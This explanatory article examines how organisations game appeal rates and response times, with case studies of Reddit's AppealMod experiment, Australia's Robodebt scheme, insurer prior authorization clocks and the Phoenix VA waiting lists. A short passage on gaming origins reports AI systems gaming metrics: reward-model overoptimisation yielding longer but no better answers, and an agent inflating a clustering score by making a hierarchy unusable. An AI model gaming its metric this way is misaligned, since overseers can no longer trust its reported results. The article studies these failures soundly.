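# How automated decision systems game appeal rates and response times, and how the gaming is detected

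## Process metrics and Goodhart's law

An automated decision system is software that decides, with little or no human involvement, how an organisation treats a person, for example whether an insurer pays for a scan, a welfare agency grants a benefit or a delivery platform lets a courier keep working. An adverse decision is one that refuses, removes or penalises, and the person who receives it can often appeal. The organisation has to convince a regulator, a client or its own board that the system works well, and it often relies on process metrics to do so. A process metric measures how decisions are handled, such as how fast they are made, how many people appeal or how many cases close, but not whether the decisions are right.

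Two common process metrics are the response time and the appeal rate, which is the number of appeals divided by the number of adverse decisions. Neither measures the error rate, which is the share of adverse decisions that are wrong, whether or not anyone appeals. A low appeal rate is sometimes evidence of a low error rate, but the appeal rate can also fall without any improvement in the decisions. This happens when people with good grounds for objecting do not know that they can, give up halfway, or send in an objection that nobody records as an appeal.

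Organisations rely on response times and appeal counts mainly because checking the decisions themselves is expensive. To establish whether an insurer wrongly refused a scan, a clinician has to read the patient's records, compare them with the policy and reach a judgement, which a second clinician may dispute. Case-management software supplies both numbers for almost nothing. Cofone and Strandburg observe in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* that decision makers turn to proxies (measurable quantities used in place of the one that matters) when they cannot in practice assess the criterion they would ideally use. Their examples are proxies for judging people, such as schooling as a sign of future job performance, but the same difficulty arises when people judge a system.

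In *Building less-flawed metrics*, Manheim (2023) writes that a metric should ideally be cheap, available, quick, simple, fair, trusted and hard to corrupt. Process metrics do well on cost and speed. To assess corruptibility, Manheim asks who can change the data. For an appeal rate, it is usually the organisation being judged, which writes the refusal letter, designs the appeal form and keeps the log.

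### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In 1971 the British monetary authorities adopted a new approach to monetary management, which *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) describes as troublesome to operate. Economists at the Bank of England had been estimating the public's demand for money with statistical equations, and *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (Hacche) reports that one of them had judged such equations accurate enough to help guide policy. Central banks that adopted monetary targets in those years picked whichever measure of money had so far shown the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of the relationships had broken down.

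In a retrospective account, which a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Charles Goodhart recalled that statistical relationships seemed to break down most for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he therefore remarked that every "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when it is used for control. He meant this as a throwaway line and says it rested on limited observation. The oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have disturbed the relationships anyway, so the monetary episode is rather thin evidence for a law. Goodhart also makes a less famous point that fits appeal rates better. Authorities that have set a target want to claim they have met it, so they may change their own behaviour or overlook manipulation by the people they regulate.

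The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar idea, arguably earlier, by studying social programmes. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his version, which holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more it will attract "corruption pressures" and distort the processes it is meant to monitor. Campbell thus predicts damage to both the indicator and the work it measures.

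In a paper from the 1970s, reprinted as Campbell (2011), Campbell describes police departments judged by their clearance rates, the proportion of crimes solved. Some officers did not record every complaint from citizens, or recorded a complaint only after solving the case. Campbell notes that these evasions are hard to check because there is no independent record of complaints. The measures also harmed the work itself. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. In an employment office, counting the cases handled led staff to hold quick, useless interviews. These examples, which Campbell took from other people's field studies, show that such distortions happen but not how often.

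The best-known wording of Goodhart's law now comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997) is about the audit of British universities. Her sentence is easier to remember than Goodhart's and much broader, but it doesn't explain why a target should spoil a measure.

### Four ways for the appeal rate to fail

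Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy when someone optimises the proxy. They identify four mechanisms that cause it: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Their examples involve wind speeds, school tests and dead cobras, but each mechanism has a counterpart in appeals.

Regressional Goodhart requires only an imperfect measure. In the simplest model, M = G + noise, where the goal G is the quality of a system's decisions and the metric M is the quality that its low appeal rate suggests. Suppose that a benefits agency tries out twenty versions of a decision model and keeps the one with the fewest appeals. That version probably decides better than average, but it probably also got lucky, for instance by being tried in a district where few people appeal anything. If quality and noise are independent,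 normally distributed and have equal variance, then on average only half of the winner's apparent lead is real. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of rational agents, calls it the easiest of the four to beat, since an analyst who knows how noisy the measure is can discount the score accordingly. The two judgements are compatible, because discounting the score allows for the gap between M and G without removing it.

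The damage from Goodhart's law depends on how the noise in the metric is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the same equation and finds only a weak effect when the noise is normal. When extreme errors are common enough that the noise has a thicker tail than the goal, the correlation between metric and goal turns negative among the top scorers. Appeals data may well have this kind of noise. An online appeal form that fails to load can cut appeals to almost nothing overnight, which better decisions are unlikely to do, so the system with the best score in a league table may be the one with the broken form.

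Extremal Goodhart occurs when a measure reaches extreme values at which its usual relationship to the goal may not hold. Suppose that among suppliers with appeal rates between 5 and 15 percent, those with fewer appeals make fewer errors. A ministry that then gives all its work to a supplier with a rate of 0.2 percent is relying on that relationship outside the range in which it was observed. Some people appeal even correct refusals, so good decisions alone are unlikely to bring the rate that low, and the figure may mainly reflect whether people know they can appeal. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can withstand. *Embedded Agency* adds that this failure is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because behaviour changes abruptly rather than gradually.

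In both of these cases the organisation merely selects among existing systems. Causal Goodhart arises when it intervenes. Few appeals accompany good decisions because people who have received a fair decision have less to object to. The influence runs from the decisions to the appeals, and forcing appeals down does nothing to the decisions. An organisation can make this mistake in several places:

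- It can alter the metric directly, for example by logging appeals as "enquiries". The number then no longer depends on the decisions.
- It can act on a link between the two. A wrong refusal leads to an appeal only if the person realises that it is wrong, and a refusal letter without reasons makes that less likely. Errors continue, and appeals stop tracking them.
- It can act on a common cause. Complete application files lead to better decisions and also to fewer misunderstandings, hence to fewer appeals. An agency that insists on complete files everywhere does some good, but the differences in appeal rates that remain between its offices now have other causes and reveal less about quality.

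The last of these is easy to overlook because the intervention is sensible. Its only drawback for the agency is that the metric becomes less informative.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. A state agency might pay a contractor a bonus for a low appeal rate, and the contractor might respond by requiring people to submit every appeal on paper with a notary's stamp. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly legendary story about people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Even without a bonus, an insurer that knows its regulator only inspects companies with many appeals has a reason to care who receives its doubtful refusals. The four mechanisms often occur together, and a single bad incentive can cause several.

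### Rewarding the measured task

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models what happens to unmeasured work when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks. The more attention the worker gives one task, the harder it is to attend to the others. The worker earns a fixed wage plus a bonus α for each unit of measured performance.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's leading example is a builder who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not the builder's care and courtesy, and without any care the job is worthless to the owner. They prove that the best contract of this form sets α, the bonus for punctuality, at zero, even if the builder does not mind risk. People will willingly do some work without a bonus. On a fixed wage, the builder does not mind how that work is divided and can follow the owner's wishes. With any positive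 bonus, an hour spent on punctuality pays better than an hour spent on care, so the builder spends every hour on punctuality.

A claims reviewer who checks the refusals that an algorithm proposes is in the same position as the builder. The employer can count closed files but cannot easily see how carefully the reviewer read them. A bonus for closed files therefore leads the reviewer to work faster and less carefully, even if the reviewer is neither lazy nor dishonest.

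The result that the employer should withdraw the bonus completely depends on extreme assumptions. In a milder version of the model, the strength of the best bonus depends on B₁ − B₂(C₁₂/C₂₂). B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the worker's costs of effort, is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. If the two tasks help each other, this fraction is negative and the case for a bonus is stronger. That could happen in claims work if well-ordered files make review both faster and more accurate.

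As evidence, Holmstrom and Milgrom point to patterns in firms' contracts. Piece rates are fairly rare in manufacturing, and firms that use them often monitor quality closely as well. Electronics firms tend to employ their own sales staff when individual sales are hard to measure. These patterns fit the theory, but they do not measure how much an incentive reduces quality. The model also describes people, who have a private cost of effort that software lacks. It therefore applies to an automated system through its staff, such as engineers who have a target for response times and none for accuracy.

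### Three origins of gaming

Gaming means improving a metric while what it stands for stays the same or gets worse. Legal writers mostly use the word for people who trick a system into a favourable decision they do not deserve. Cofone and Strandburg think fear of this is overblown, and point out that decision makers also act strategically and have private interests that do not fully match society's. With appeal rates and response times, the concern is the organisation's own conduct.

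The definition does not require intent. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) notes that agents can "stumble into or intentionally exploit" a metric's weaknesses. For appeal rates, it helps to distinguish three origins of gaming.

Sometimes a manager designs the gaming. Campbell recounts a school experiment in Texarkana that paid private contractors according to pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test and defended this by arguing that the agreed goal was, by definition, a higher score on that test. ISRF's *Target Culture and How To Defeat It* describes similar deliberate gaming by managers of English hospitals under a waiting-time target.

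An organisation can also start gaming a measure without anyone planning it. Manheim describes managers who forget that a measure is an imperfect proxy and come to treat it as the goal, a confusion known as surrogation. Gaming can spread by imitation too. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* discusses an account of Goodhart's law in which cultural evolution produces the effect. For example, one office might happen to use a refusal letter that draws few appeals because it explains little. Other offices might then copy the letter because of that office's good figures, until after some years every office uses it.

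Finally, a system can learn to game a metric through training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI models trained against a learned score, describes a hypothetical case in which long answers tend to be good for some other reason, so the scoring model may come to reward length. Further optimisation then produces longer answers that are no better. A system trained on complaints or appeals could learn to game them in a similar way. A related failure can occur without training. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) reports on an AI agent that had to improve the coherence of a hierarchy of categories. The agent found that more and finer clusters raised the score, but the deep levels of the hierarchy shrank to single items, which made it unusable. Even after the developers added a limit and further metrics, none of 15 runs met all three usability criteria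 at once.

Deliberate gaming may leave evidence such as a memo or an instruction to staff, but figures can also become misleading through drift or learning, which may leave no such record. When there is no record, an inquiry that looks only for intent will clear the organisation even though its figures are misleading.

### The case for process metrics

There are serious arguments for process metrics. Manheim, though a critic, acknowledges that measurement has made evaluation possible and has brought improvements in medicine, education and business. Speed is also partly a goal in its own right, since even a correct approval is worth little if it arrives after the patient has given up on treatment. A metric affected only by regressional Goodhart is still useful, because systems with fewer appeals still make better decisions on average, though the difference is smaller than their figures suggest.

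An appeal rate can fall because an organisation has improved. Its system may make fewer mistakes, its staff may catch more of them before decisions go out, or its letters may explain correct refusals more clearly, so that more people accept them. Treating every fall as evidence that appeals are being suppressed would penalise organisations for these improvements.

Campbell contrasts American voting statistics, which people distrusted because jobs, money and power depended on them, with census figures, which were widely trusted and had until recently played little part in political decisions. By the same reasoning, an appeal rate that carries no bonus or penalty may be quite a good warning sign, but it becomes less reliable as more comes to depend on it. Campbell still wanted to measure, but with outside evaluators like the one who uncovered the Texarkana scheme. An agency whose appeals have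 halved can likewise make its case by letting outsiders re-examine a random sample of uncontested refusals.

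## How an appeal rate can fall while errors remain

Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, 100 of them wrong. Twenty people appeal wrong denials and win, and nobody else appeals. The appeal rate is 2 percent. The other 80 wrong denials are uncorrected errors, meaning wrong adverse decisions that nobody reverses.

The following year the appeal rate is 1 percent. The insurer may have become more careful and made only 50 errors, while one in five of those wrongly refused still appealed. Or it may have made the same 100 errors and switched to a more confusing letter, so only one in ten of those wrongly refused appealed.

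| | Wrong denials | Appeals (all successful) | Appeal rate | Overturn rate | Uncorrected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 20 | 2% | 100% | 80 |
| Half as many errors | 50 | 10 | 1% | 100% | 40 |
| Half the chance of an appeal | 100 | 10 | 1% | 100% | 90 |

The overturn rate, the number of reversed decisions divided by the number of appeals decided, does not distinguish these cases because everyone who appeals wins. If e is the error rate and q is the chance that a wrong denial leads to an appeal, the appeal rate in this example is e × q, and uncorrected errors make up e × (1 − q) of all denials. Halving either factor halves the appeal rate. Halving e also halves the uncorrected errors, but halving q raises them from 80 to 90. The starting appeal rate of 2 percent is also consistent with very different values of e. The insurer would report the same rate with 20 wrong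 denials that all led to appeals, or with 500 of which one in 25 did. Only a check of unappealed decisions would narrow the range much.

Real appeals also include hopeless ones. If 30 people with correct denials had appealed too and lost, the insurer would have started with an appeal rate of 5 percent and an overturn rate of 40 percent. A form that deterred only those 30 people would lower the appeal rate to 2 percent and raise the overturn rate to 100 percent without leaving any more errors uncorrected. So an organisation can deliberately reduce appeals without doing harm if only people with no case give up.

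### Where objections disappear

Seven steps lead from a wrong refusal to its reversal. The person has to receive notice of the decision, understand the reason for it, think an appeal is worthwhile and file one. The organisation then has to record the appeal, review it and reverse the decision. After that, someone has to apply the lesson to later cases, which matters to everyone else affected by the same mistake.

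Losses multiply across the steps. If four in five justified objections survive each step, 33 out of 100 reach the organisation's log and 21 end in a reversal, although no single step looks especially bad. Where an objection fails also determines which figure changes. If it fails before anyone logs it, the appeal rate falls. If a reviewer wrongly rejects it, the appeal rate stays the same and the overturn rate falls, which the organisation can present as evidence that its original decisions were sound. If the reviewer grants it but nobody applies the lesson, the problem doesn't show in either figure.

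People cannot contest a decision they have not heard about. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) cites reports by the AI Now Institute that American states using algorithms to make decisions had repeatedly violated people's right to due process, including by giving no notice of a decision, explaining it badly and providing too little information on how to appeal. Software faults can also keep people from learning why a decision was made. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) describes a pilot with 88 people whom moderators had banned from a Reddit forum. In four cases the ban message gave no reason, which the moderators blamed on a bug in a tool they used on their phones.

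People may miss the reason for a decision even when they are given it. Of the 34 people in the pilot who completed an appeal form, 11 wrote that they did not know why they had been banned, although the message had told them. Sometimes the organisation itself cannot supply the reason. The Houston school district rated its teachers with a statistical model and ended some of their contracts, but the private company behind the model treated its code and methods as trade secrets. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes how twelve teachers and their union successfully argued in court that they could not meaningfully challenge the dismissals. Someone who has lost less than a teacher's salary is unlikely to go to court to learn the grounds for a decision.

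People who do understand the reason may still expect nothing from an appeal. Lyons and colleagues summarise a survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 social media users, of whom 230 had appealed against the removal of their content and 245 had chosen not to. Some of the 245 did not know how to appeal, and some did not expect a response. That doubt was reasonable, because people who did appeal complained of receiving no reply or no resolution. An organisation that ignores appeals this year may therefore receive fewer next year. The survey cannot show how many removals were mistakes, and some of the 245 presumably accepted theirs. Expectations also vary from person to person, which matters if an organisation can predict who will appeal.

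Filing an appeal takes time and sometimes money. A complaint becomes an appeal only if the organisation counts it as one, and in Campbell's account police officers left complaints unrecorded. In Australian administrative law, the first step is usually an internal review, in which the agency reconsiders its own decision. Lyons and colleagues ask whether an algorithm reviewing another algorithm's decision would reach the same result. An Australian court that finds a decision unlawful can order the agency to decide again but cannot make the new decision itself, so a person who wins in court may receive the same refusal again with a better justification.

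### The AppealMod experiment

Organisations often defend adding friction (time, effort or uncertainty) to the objection process by saying it mostly deters people with weak cases. Atreja and colleagues tested this claim in a randomised field experiment on r/pics, a photo-sharing community on Reddit with more than 29 million members. The volunteer moderators, who can ban people from posting, told the researchers that users could appeal in a single sentence, while moderators had to look through the user's history, ask questions and put up with a good deal of abuse.

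The experiment ran for four months from April 2022 and covered users who replied to a permanent ban. It randomly assigned 438 of them to a control group, whose messages went straight to the moderators, and 442 to a treatment group. A bot sent each treated user a link to a form and hid all their messages from the moderators until they completed it. On the form, users copied out the reason for their ban, described their behaviour and the circumstances, and wrote about how they might act differently in future. They also had to explain the rule that led to the ban in their own words and pick out which of five sample comments the community should allow. The median completion time was 4 minutes and 50 seconds. A human moderator made the final decision in both groups.

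| | Control | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| People who appealed | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators could see | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals that moderators answered | 263 | 105 |
| Appeals granted | 48 | 42 |
| Granted, as a share of visible appeals | 11% | 32% |
| Granted, as a share of submitted appeals | 11% | 9.5% |

Seventy percent of the treated users never finished the form. If Reddit counted only completed forms as appeals, its appeal rate would have fallen by about 70 percent, even though the bans were the same and roughly as many people objected to them. The success rate per visible appeal nearly triples, from 11 to 32 percent, because 311 appeals are no longer in the denominator. Per submitted appeal, it falls from 11 to 9.5 percent. A platform that published only the 32 percent figure could claim a generous appeals process, even though a banned user who wrote in had about the same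 chance of reinstatement as before, or a slightly lower one.

Atreja and colleagues conclude that the form filtered out mainly insincere and abusive appeals, and they have some good evidence for this, since the form clearly did not deter users at random. Automated scoring flagged the first messages of 57 treated users as toxic, and only 9 percent of those users completed the form, compared with 33 percent of the others. The researchers also trained a simple statistical model on 6,543 earlier appeals to predict from the wording of a first message whether moderators would grant the appeal. Among treated users, a predicted chance of success ten percentage points higher went with 40 percent higher odds of completing the form.

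The form did not sort appeals very cleanly either. In the researchers' regression, a user whose message had an even chance of success would still abandon the form about one time in three. Of the 311 abandoned appeals, 259 had not been flagged as toxic, and nobody directly measured whether the users were sincere. The paper's discussion nevertheless describes the people who gave up as either insincere or toxic. Its limitations section is more careful, noting that some of them showed no toxic behaviour and that non-native English speakers may have found the form harder.

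The researchers found no statistically significant difference in the number of successful appeals, 48 against 42, but with so few successes the experiment could easily have missed a large one. A 95 percent confidence interval calculated from these counts runs from about 40 percent fewer successes in the treatment group to almost 30 percent more, so the form might have prevented four in ten appeals that would otherwise have succeeded. The totals may also be similar because the form helped some users win while others with an equally good case gave up on it. Moderators said that the answers on the form gave them useful context, and they answered 80 percent of the visible appeals in the treatment group compared with 60 percent in the control group.

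It is also unclear how many of the granted appeals corrected a mistake. The moderators were judging their own team's bans, and they told the researchers that they were more likely to reinstate people who apologised and less likely to reinstate those who did not accept that they had done wrong. That is a reasonable way to decide who deserves a second chance, but it disadvantages people who did nothing wrong. The appeal form also assumes that they committed the offence, so they would have to choose between being honest and feigning regret. Moderators did acknowledge that they sometimes banned people by mistake, for instance because they had missed a joke. Since nobody outside the team examined the bans, the experiment can only measure how many people the moderators forgave, not how many mistaken bans remained. The prediction model has the same weakness because it learned from the moderators'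 past decisions.

Finally, the experiment included only banned users who had already written to the moderators, so it did not measure whether users knew about their bans, understood them or chose to object. Some users might not start an appeal if they knew about the form beforehand.

For r/pics the arrangement may well be worth it. The moderators are unpaid, the form spared them most of the abusive messages, and banned users can still look at the pictures. Atreja and colleagues suggest that people would put up with more friction where a ban matters more to them. They may be right about motivation, but a five-minute web form is a poor guide to whether people can complete an appeal against an insurer or a welfare agency. Such an appeal can require medical records or old payslips, and the people who need to produce them may be ill or short of money.

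### When almost everyone has a case

Administrative burden is what people have to go through to deal with an agency, including learning the rules, collecting documents and coping with the stress. Its effect on eligible people is hard to observe because those who give up usually leave no record of whether they were in the right. Atreja and colleagues cite research in which users with real grievances found reporting online harassment burdensome and ineffective. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, a much larger group would have been justified in objecting, because the method used to calculate their debts was unlawful.

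Robodebt was an automated programme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits, run by the Department of Human Services and the Department of Social Services from 2015. Its software used income averaging, which took a person's earnings over a longer period from tax data and spread them evenly across the fortnights in that period. A student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight of the year, so the student appears to have concealed A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits. In 2023 a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, found that the method was inaccurate and unlawful.

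*Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) describes how Robodebt shifted the work of gathering evidence from compliance officers to welfare recipients. Before Robodebt, officers manually examined the files where an overpayment seemed most likely, and often asked the recipient and the employer for information. Under Robodebt, the recipient received an income figure and had to provide the details to disprove it. The department assumed an overpayment if it found the explanation unsatisfactory or if the person did not respond for whatever reason, including confusion or a letter sent to an old address. It also assumed that the recipient was at fault and added a 10 percent "recovery fee".

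The department raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, according to *Accountability and justice*, a report calling for a royal commission. It pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. Kyrou, drawing on the Royal Commission's findings, counts 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 in which the first level of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviews federal decisions, questioned the legal basis for averaging. The tribunal accepted averaging in about 114 others. It therefore made about 545 such decisions, roughly one for every 800 people with a debt, and questioned the legal basis for averaging in 79 percent of them.

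This comparison is rough. Some people will have had their debt corrected earlier in an internal review, and others may have won at the tribunal on different grounds. There is also no comparison group that faced the same debts with a simpler process, so the figures cannot show whether people were kept from appealing by the burden of proof, ignorance of the right to appeal, or fear of the debt collectors. But very few people reached the tribunal on this point and most of those who did were right, so the department would have been badly wrong to take the small number of cases as a sign that the debts were sound.

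Some of the burden outlasted the scheme. Community Legal Centres Australia complains in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that debt letters still contain little information about why or how a debt arose. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommends in its *Report* (2023) that the welfare agency consider circumstances that affect people's ability to respond to it, and that it generally suspend recovery while someone is disputing a debt.

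### How the department lost cases and kept the scheme

In March 2017 the tribunal member Terry Carney, a law professor, set aside a Robodebt decision because averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a debt in law. Carney had required the department to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written submissions left two of his questions unanswered and did not consider whether averaging was lawful. After the ruling, the department concluded it had no grounds to challenge it and carried on averaging for more than two years. It also failed to tell the tribunal about the ruling in later cases, although its duties as a government litigant required it to.

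The tribunal's structure made this possible. At the first level, hearings were private, only the applicant attended, and the tribunal did not publish its decisions. A party that disagreed with the result could appeal to a second level, where both sides had to appear and the tribunal usually published its reasons. Applicants who won had nothing to appeal, so only the department could bring a ruling against it to public attention, and it never did. According to Kyrou, its lawyers reviewed the lost cases and found no error of law to challenge. In May 2018 they advised against one challenge because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole approach.

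A department normally changes its practice if it accepts a ruling and appeals if it does not. By doing neither, the department could cancel one debt and keep raising others the same way. It justified this by pointing out that tribunal members did not all reject averaging, and the roughly 114 decisions in its favour gave that argument some support. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the Royal Commission's conclusion that the Department of Social Services "was shielded from the adverse publicity" that public knowledge of the rulings would have brought.

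The wins did little for other people with the same kind of debt. Someone who received a debt notice in 2018 had no practical way of learning that the tribunal had already rejected the method hundreds of times, and had to work out the argument themselves. Tribunal members who had not seen Carney's ruling were in a similar position, because the department did not tell them about it. The successful applicants got through all the stages above, but each reversal corrected only one case.

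The rulings were not widely shared inside the department either. Nobody told its secretary about them, though the secretary had a legal duty to take relevant tribunal decisions into account when administering social security law. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the internal reviews at the Department of Human Services, admitted to the Royal Commission that she had never read a tribunal finding that the debts were not legally enforceable. That was the ruling most relevant to the staff under her, who reviewed objections at the first stage.

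The preface to the Royal Commission's report on Robodebt, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), blames public servants who went to great lengths to oblige ministers "on a quest for savings". It also describes dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the department was chasing a low appeal rate. Robodebt is better evidence about the last stage of an objection than about whether metrics motivate organisations. An organisation with a different aim can still produce figures in which few people appeal, those who succeed get their money back and nothing appears to be outstanding.

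The scheme ended by other routes. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts calculated solely from averaged income, and in 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero all debts that were based wholly or partly on averaging. Unlike an individual appeal, the class action put the same fault before a court on behalf of many people at once. Lyons and colleagues think that letting people contest individual algorithmic decisions may not reveal a systemic fault such as discriminatory bias, and that third-party audits may suit that task better.

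Several of the Royal Commission's recommendations address this last stage. They include a system for alerting senior officials to significant tribunal rulings, the publication of first-level decisions with important legal conclusions, and a body with the power to audit automated decision-making. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* advises every agency whose decisions a tribunal can review to learn from the results.

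Kyrou, a judge, was confident in 2024 that the bill for a replacement tribunal would prevent another Robodebt. The bill requires the tribunal to publish significant decisions and report systemic problems to ministers, and lets it compel an agency to attend a hearing. The tribunal's president can also refer an important issue to a senior panel, whose decisions other members normally have to consider in similar cases. Kyrou thinks such a tribunal would have taken up averaging by March 2017, but he concedes that the department could have avoided a panel ruling by offering to settle. An agency could therefore still protect a doubtful method by settling with the strongest challengers one at a time, though the tribunal would now have a duty to look for patterns.

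Carney (2026) argues in *Australian Social Services Scandals* that legal reform has done well by individuals with a grievance about social security but has not adequately addressed systemic harms. A later case, examined in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the TCF*, gives some support to this. The Targeted Compliance Framework is an automated system that can suspend or cancel job seekers' income support. The responsible department had failed to update its policies and software after a change in the law, and took a long time to notice. In late 2024 and early 2025, the media also reported that several computer failures, some dating back to 2018, had led the system to suspend or cancel payments incorrectly.

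## How response times improve without better decisions

An organisation that reports its response times usually decides when the clock starts, pauses and stops, and which cases count. By changing these rules, it can report faster decisions while everyone waits as long as before. It can also shorten the actual wait by making faster but worse decisions.

Suppose a patient's plan requires prior authorization, which means the insurer must approve care before it takes place. On 1 March, a doctor asks the insurer to approve a scan. The insurer's software finds that a code is missing and treats the request as incomplete, so the clock starts only when the doctor resubmits it on 8 March. On 12 March the insurer asks for older records and pauses the clock. The records arrive on 19 March, and the insurer approves the scan on 22 March. The insurer records a response time of seven days, although the patient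 waited 21.

The insurer could report an even better figure by refusing the request on 12 March for lack of records. When the doctor sends them a week later, they count as a new request, which the insurer approves in three days. The two decisions took four and three days, so the average response time is 3.5 days, although the patient still waits until 22 March for approval.

These rules make some sense because an insurer can't decide whether to approve a scan without the relevant records, and it shouldn't be blamed for a doctor who takes a week to send them. But an insurer can game the rules by asking for papers that it doesn't need or already has. The recorded time looks the same in both cases, so an outsider also needs the time from the first request to the final answer. Another possible sign of gaming is bunching, where an unusual number of decisions fall just inside a time limit.

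### What averages leave out

Average response times can mislead even when every wait is measured correctly. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests. Software approves 600 of them in one minute each, and the other 400 wait 12 days for a human reviewer. The median wait, or the middle value when the waits are sorted, is one minute. The mean is 4.8 days, although 40 percent of people wait 12 days.

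The table compares this with an earlier system in which staff decided every request in five days, and adds two variations.

| | Median | Mean | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff decide all 1,000 requests | 5 days | 5 days | 5 days |
| Software approves 600, and 400 wait 12 days | 1 minute | 4.8 days | 12 days |
| Software approves 600, and 400 wait 60 days | 1 minute | 24 days | 60 days |
| As in the second row, plus 1,000 new requests that software approves at once | 1 minute | 2.4 days | 12 days |

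With the software, the median falls from five days to one minute, even though 400 people wait more than twice as long as before. The median stays at one minute even if their wait grows to 60 days. The mean rises when waits get longer, but the insurer can halve it by requiring prior authorization for another 1,000 treatments that it always approves. Both problems affect the response times that US insurers publish.

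People in the slow group also risk being denied. In TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, Stacie Sutter of Ensemble Health Partners, which handles billing for hospitals and doctors, accepts insurers' claim that AI does not itself deny care, but points out that it decides which requests go to a reviewer who may deny them. In the example above, everyone whose request is refused has waited 12 days, and the median describes only approvals. Sutter wants insurers to publish turnaround, denial and overturn rates separately for the requests that software sends to reviewers and for the rest. Her company works for the insurers' opponents in these disputes, but the arithmetic supports her, and separate figures would be just as useful for WISeR, Medicare's pilot of AI screening in six states.

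### The Phoenix waiting lists

In 2014 a whistleblower alleged that 40 veterans had died while waiting for appointments at the Phoenix VA Health Care System, a hospital and several clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Staff scheduled the appointments, but a computer calculated the waiting times from the dates they entered. An automated decision system's reported response times depend on recorded dates in the same way.

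The interim report from the department's independent watchdog, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014), compared recorded and actual waits for a random sample of 226 new patients who had completed a first primary care appointment. The final report, *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014), tested figures that the hospital's director had claimed as achievements.

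| | Recorded or claimed | Inspector General's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait in the sample of 226 | 24 days | 115 days |
| Share of the sample waiting over 14 days | 43% | 84% |
| New patients seen within 14 days, August 2013 | 50% | 16% |
| Primary care appointments within 7 days of the date the patient wanted, June–August 2013 | 86% | 59% |

The corrected figures probably still understate the problem, because they cover only completed appointments and exclude everyone still waiting. However, at least a quarter of the 226 patients had received some care in the meantime, for instance in the emergency department.

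For new patients, most of the discrepancy arose because the clock started late, when a scheduler created an appointment or put the veteran on the official electronic waiting list. In April 2014 that list had about 1,400 names, but the Inspector General found more than 3,500 other veterans who were waiting without being on it, so their official waits had not begun. About 1,800 of them had requested an appointment when they enrolled and were listed in a computer report, but the scheduling department did not use it to contact them. Others had phoned a helpline, whose staff sent their details to a printer in another office. Staff there did not collect the printouts every day, and some schedulers kept printouts in their desks for weeks. Staff destroyed the printouts after dealing with them because they contained personal information, so the Inspector General could not trace everyone affected.

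For established patients, the wait was instead measured from the date they preferred to be seen. Many schedulers looked up the next free appointment, asked whether it would suit the patient, and then entered that date as the patient's preferred date, so the recorded wait was zero days. Thirty of the 40 schedulers and supervisors whom the Inspector General asked about this based the preferred date on availability, and 66 percent of established patients' primary care appointments showed no wait. When a long wait still appeared in a report, some staff rebooked the same appointment with a later preferred date, which overwrote the old record.

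The hospital also closed 344 pending referrals to its urology department, which was short of doctors, without first working out how the patients would get care. The Inspector General reviewed 115 of these patients. Sixty-eight had not received a urology appointment, though a few no longer wanted or needed one. The other 47 saw a urologist outside the VA after an average of 167 days.

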